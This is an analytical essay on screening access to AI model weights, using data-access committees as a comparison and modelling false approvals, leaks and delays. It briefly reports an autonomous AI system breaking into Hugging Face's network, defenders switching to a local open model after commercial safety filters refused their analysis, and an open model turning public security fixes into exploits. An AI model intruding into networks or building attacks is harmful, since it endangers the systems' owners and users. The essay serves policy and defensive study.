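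A request can reveal little about its sender. In July 2026, an autonomous AI system broke into part of Hugging Face's network, and staff wanted commercial AI models to analyse more than 17,000 logged events. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the model providers' safety filters blocked the work because they could not tell a defender from an attacker. A proposal to study how viruses escape immunity is just as ambiguous, but a human reviewer, unlike a filter, can phone the applicant's employer.

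NIH's reviewers have rarely tried to judge character, and the published procedure has no step for it, so we can't infer from their record how well they would do with interviews and references. UK Biobank does ask whether an applicant is a genuine researcher, and by its own account it kept Emil Kirkegaard out. These points are a good answer to the claim that screening for intent can't work, but developers still lack evidence that it does, which is a poor basis for giving out weights they can't take back.

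A gate could also replace reviewers' judgement with a rule they can check, such as requiring approval from the applicant's biosafety committee. That would make the decision more like those data committees already make. But reviewers would then be checking paperwork, which did not screen out Pesta, who had a tenured post and his university's signature on his requests.

### One leaked copy

Misuse of data usually harms only the people in the dataset and the groups they belong to. Someone with a copy of a model's weights can use the model against anyone, and the developer generally cannot monitor that use, as *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes.

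An ordinary misuser doesn't need the skill to remove a model's safeguards. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a professional team can remove them once and post the altered copy for everyone else. The framework comes from Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI, the Chinese company that makes the GLM models.

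A data committee that refuses nine of ten misusers prevents roughly nine tenths of the misuse. If a developer screening requests for model weights refuses the same share, the one misuser it approves can still post the model online, where the other nine can download it. The developer therefore has to care much more about the chance that any misuser gets through than about the share it turns away.

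Data can spread too. One of the Alibaba listings seemed to cover all 500,000 UK Biobank volunteers, and the charity could not have recalled a copy after a sale. Another buyer of those records could harm the same 500,000 people again, whereas another holder of a model could pursue a different project with different victims.

A better objection is that many false approvals would never produce a public copy. An intelligence service that obtained a model, for example, would gain nothing by posting it. Tse and colleagues also note that the largest open models need so much computing power and expertise that the risk from them is concentrated among well-resourced actors. This is less reassuring for biological models, which are often small enough to run on one machine.

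### How many false approvals to expect

The following figures are illustrative. Suppose 5,000 people a year apply for a gated model, 0.1 per cent of them (five people) intend to misuse or leak it, and reviewers refuse 90 per cent of those. With *N* applicants, a base rate *b* and a share *c* of ill-intentioned applicants refused, the expected number of false approvals is:

*N* × *b* × (1 − *c*) = 5,000 × 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.5 a year

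If the applications are independent, the chance of at least one false approval in a year is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^5,000, or about 39 per cent. Over ten years the developer can expect five, and the chance of having none is under 1 per cent.

| Change to the example | False approvals a year | Chance of at least one in a year | Expected over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 39% | 5 |
| 500 applicants | 0.05 | 5% | 0.5 |
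| 50,000 applicants | 5 | 99% | 50 |
| 0.01% ill-intentioned | 0.05 | 5% | 0.5 |
| 1% ill-intentioned | 5 | 99% | 50 |
| Reviewers refuse 99% of them | 0.05 | 5% | 0.5 |
| Reviewers refuse 50% of them | 2.5 | 92% | 25 |
| Reviewers refuse 20% of them | 4 | 98% | 40 |

The last row describes a committee that can't recognise bad intent and refuses a fifth of all applicants, roughly the share that NIH's committees refuse. If only one false approval in ten led to a public copy, the starting case would give a 5 per cent chance of a public leak each year and a 39 per cent chance over ten years.

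The starting case implies one false approval for every 10,000 applicants, and a rough comparison with NIH suggests that this is not absurd. NIH has approved more than 92,000 requests. At four per investigator, that would be about 23,000 people, and the same rate would produce two or three false approvals. The public record contains two cases that look like deliberate deception: Pesta, who denies it, and the researcher with the fake American affiliation. The match is partly luck, because many investigators come back year after year, so there are fewer than 23,000 of them, and the count omits misuse that nobody noticed.

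The assumption of independence overstates how well the gate works. A misuser with a 10 per cent chance per attempt who applies five times under different names has a 41 per cent chance of getting in. If ten developers gate similar models and review applications separately, the same misuser has a 65 per cent chance of getting at least one model by applying to all ten. The 90 per cent in the example has to hold after all those attempts.

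Honest users may cause more leaks than dishonest ones. GAO's list since July 2018 includes seven security breaches and three cases in which unapproved people got data, against roughly 50,000 approvals. At that rate, 5,000 approvals a year would lead to about one such incident a year, twice the number of false approvals in the starting case. Not every server breach would expose the weights, and a file of several hundred gigabytes is too large to email by accident. But a famous restricted model is a more tempting target than a set of diabetes genotypes.

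### Waiting, and the models that nobody gates

Light screening should be quick. Google DeepMind asks AlphaFold 3 applicants for very little and aims to answer them in two or three business days. NTI's stricter levels require staff to make video calls, read grant documents and talk to colleagues. If that took two hours per applicant, 5,000 applicants would need 10,000 hours of review, about a year's work for six full-time reviewers. NIH decided it could not closely review even half that many requests from countries of concern. A developer that also requires an employer's signature will add the step that delayed many dbGaP users for weeks or months.

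If weight tiers follow the data record, requests will be answered in days at the lower levels and in weeks or months at the top, with a backlog wherever a small academic group does its own vetting. Even today's light access controls generate queries. In the Hugging Face discussions that Liu and colleagues classified, access permission was the most common topic under access and licensing, with 85 cases, mainly requests to be let in.

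Geneticists faced with delay tend to use whatever data are readily available. For general-purpose AI, the readily available substitutes are open-weight models, which are now quite good. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, a gap similar to that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2, an open model released in June 2026, to be about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which came out six months earlier.

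In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the gap between open-weight and closed models in computer security. On 70 short tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, it got about as far as a model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI had put the gap at six to ten months through most of 2025. One long simulated attack cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and about $85 with the closed models it matched.

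If approval for a weight tier took the five to six months that Treehouse averaged for controlled data, an applicant for a leading general model could often download an ungated one of similar ability before getting an answer. Most people would surely not wait. When the filters blocked their analysis, Hugging Face's staff ran GLM-5.2 on their own machines. This is only a partial example of avoidance, because they were avoiding a filter rather than an application form and also wanted to keep the attacker's data in house. They advised other defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready before an incident.

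*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) notes that malicious actors can also switch models if a single developer releases an equally capable one without restrictions. Gating a model therefore protects against misuse only until an open model matches it. If that takes six months, the example gives an expected 0.25 false approvals in that time and a 22 per cent chance of at least one. The ten-year figures are relevant to a hub that keeps gating new models, or to a model that no open model matches.

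*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) goes further, arguing that closing access merely moves the security problem to places that are harder to see and govern. It compares weights to encryption software, which anyone can copy, rather than to centrifuges, which have to be built and shipped. The argument is persuasive where an ungated equivalent exists but much weaker where none does, and an average lag can hide such cases.

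In April 2026, two closed models made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen. AISI warns that its results do not predict whether open models will match them. The Decoder reports that British and American government testers later found the open model Kimi K3 ahead of GLM-5.2 but far behind the leading US models on offensive cyber tasks. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the cyber gap between open and closed models at six to seven months, but its test differs from AISI's, so comparing the two figures doesn't show that the gap has grown.

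None of these measurements covers biological design tools, for which NTI wrote its tiers. A model trained on unpublished laboratory results might have no ungated equal for years. Researchers kept from it would have to drop the question or use a worse tool, and misusers would have the same difficulty. Avoidance would therefore hinder research more than it would with a chatbot, and the gate would do more to prevent misuse. People who study how a particular model works can't switch either, because another model would not answer their question.

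### What supporters of tiers can reply

One reply is that a gate can be worth having even if it doesn't stop a determined thief, because most people with bad intentions may be casual about them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* accepts that nobody can withdraw all copies of released weights, but says that removing a model from hosting sites is a significant barrier to many casual malicious users. If requiring a real name deterred nine tenths of the ill-intentioned people in the example and none of the honest ones, the share of applicants with bad intentions would fall to about 0.01 per cent, and the yearly chance of a false approval would fall from 39 per cent to 5 per cent.

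This is the best argument for even a light gate. Its weakness is that the gate keeps out casual misusers only until a more serious person gets in and posts a copy they can use. Hubs would have to keep taking down copies, which at present often aren't gated. *It's Time to Act on the Risk of Efficient Personalized Text Generation* (2025) notes that Hugging Face doesn't require fine-tuned versions, or even direct copies, of a gated model to keep the gate.

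Supporters can also point to tracing. The same paper suggests slightly altering the weights in each download so that a leaked copy identifies the account it came from, much as Google DeepMind does with AlphaFold 3. Tse and colleagues say that people can defeat such marks with some effort, but that the marks make anonymous misuse harder. The UK Biobank case is encouraging because the charity traced the listed data to particular projects and banned those responsible.

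Tracing works best against people with something to lose. A mark on stolen weights would lead to the victim of the theft, and a copy obtained under a false name could not be traced to anyone. The law may be little help, because *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) reports that it is unclear whether copyright covers models, which casts doubt on licences that restrict their use. A signed agreement is a contract and depends less on copyright, but it binds only the signer and perhaps the employer, not a stranger who finds the leaked copy.

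A tier could verify identity better than NIH did. There is plenty of room to improve, since Longpre and colleagues found that owners of gated models on Hugging Face often get only a username and an email address. A call to the university would probably have exposed the fake affiliation in the ABCD case. But identity checks would not have flagged Pesta, the three Chinese institutions in the Biobank case, or the customer whose employee leaked Mistral's model, because they were all who they said they were.

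Suppose that half the ill-intentioned applicants in the example use false identities and the other half are genuine researchers. Good identity checks catch 95 per cent of the first group, but reviewers refuse only 20 per cent of the second, the same rate as for honest applicants. Together, the checks and reviewers stop 57.5 per cent of ill-intentioned applicants, which leaves about 2.1 false approvals a year and an 88 per cent chance of at least one. Identity checks are cheap and worth doing, but here they would not bring that share close to the 90 per cent in the starting case.

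### Designs the record favours

A model hub should verify a user's identity first, and one check is enough for all its models. Tse and colleagues see hosting platforms as the natural place for such checks because developers lose contact with users after the download. A shared check would spare researchers from proving their identity to every developer. It would also let a thief with one stolen account get more models, so the hub should check identity again before releasing the most dangerous ones.

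Reviewers should next ask whether the work needs the weights or could use a hosted version. Trial-data platforms are good at judging a similar question, whether the data can answer what the applicant wants to know, and a technically competent reviewer could judge this one too. The fewer copies a hub sends out, the fewer can be stolen. A misuser can still invent a technical reason, but convincing an expert of it is harder than claiming good intentions.

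Most other decisions could follow published categories, much as the Broad Institute proposed for consent restrictions. For weights, a category might be "employee of a verified university, using an approved secure computing service, for a model at level 2". Staff or software can confirm each of those facts. A country-based category is also easy to apply, but NIH's rule shows how many honest people it can shut out.

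The hub should give standard cases standard answers within a few days and publish that deadline. It could also offer approval in advance so that a hospital's security team, for example, would not have to apply during an attack.

More of the effort should go into what happens after approval. All of Us can audit its users because they work on its own platform, and a hub that lets researchers use weights inside a protected workspace could do the same. For copies held elsewhere, auditors could visit a random sample of holders and inspect how they store the files, instead of relying on attestation as NIH does. Hubs could also search their own pages for leaked versions. Tse and colleagues describe methods for inferring which model an altered copy came from, which would let a hub apply the original model's access requirements to the copy.

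For models that will probably become open anyway, a tier can give defenders a head start. Tse and colleagues give the example of Z.AI's GLM-5.3. The company first let vetted security partners evaluate the model in controlled settings, then widened access, and published the weights after completing its safety evaluations. The published model could still do harm. In late October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users into working attacks for about $1,000 each.

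If a single public copy of a model would be a disaster, the example is a reason not to offer any download tier for it. Even with 500 applicants a year and reviewers who refuse nine tenths of ill-intentioned applicants, the chance of approving at least one of them over ten years is 39 per cent. It would be safer to keep the model on the developer's servers or to leave the dangerous material out of the training data, which Tse and colleagues rank among the most durable defences.

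### What a hub should publish

These forecasts are easy to test because a hub already records most of the data needed. Hugging Face logs every request, decision and download, including downloads of ungated models by people who gave up on a gated one. It could publish totals without naming anyone.

| Prediction | Figures to publish | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Most completed requests succeed, and most refusals concern paperwork or eligibility | Applicants and requests, counted separately; approvals, refusals, returns and withdrawals; reasons | Many refusals for bad intent that later evidence confirms |
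| Gates that need an employer's signature take weeks or months | Median and slowest-tenth times from opening the form to downloading the weights | Such gates routinely finish within a week |
| Researchers switch to ungated models when these are nearly as good | People who open the form but don't finish it, and what they download in the next 30 days | Switching is no more common where a close substitute exists |
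| Genuine users cause most leaks, and outsiders or automatic searches find them | Each leak, its source, and how and when somebody found it | Most leaks trace to false identities, or users report most of them |
| Reviewers catch false employers far more often than false purposes | Results of planted test applications | Similar rates for both |

Leak counts will take years to show whether a gate works. Under the starting assumptions, a year has a 61 per cent chance of passing without a false approval, so one clean year is weak evidence. It would take about six clean years in a row to make chance an unlikely explanation, assuming the hub learns of every misuse, which NIH doesn't.

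A hub could test its reviewers within months by sending them 100 fictitious requests. Half would come from people who don't work where they claim, and half from real employees (with their consent) whose stated purpose hides another. If reviewers caught 48 of the first 50 and 12 of the second 50, the developer would know that review catches false affiliations far more often than hidden purposes, and could use that to decide whether to send out the weights. The hub would have to keep the test secret from reviewers and space out the requests so that honest applicants didn't wait longer.
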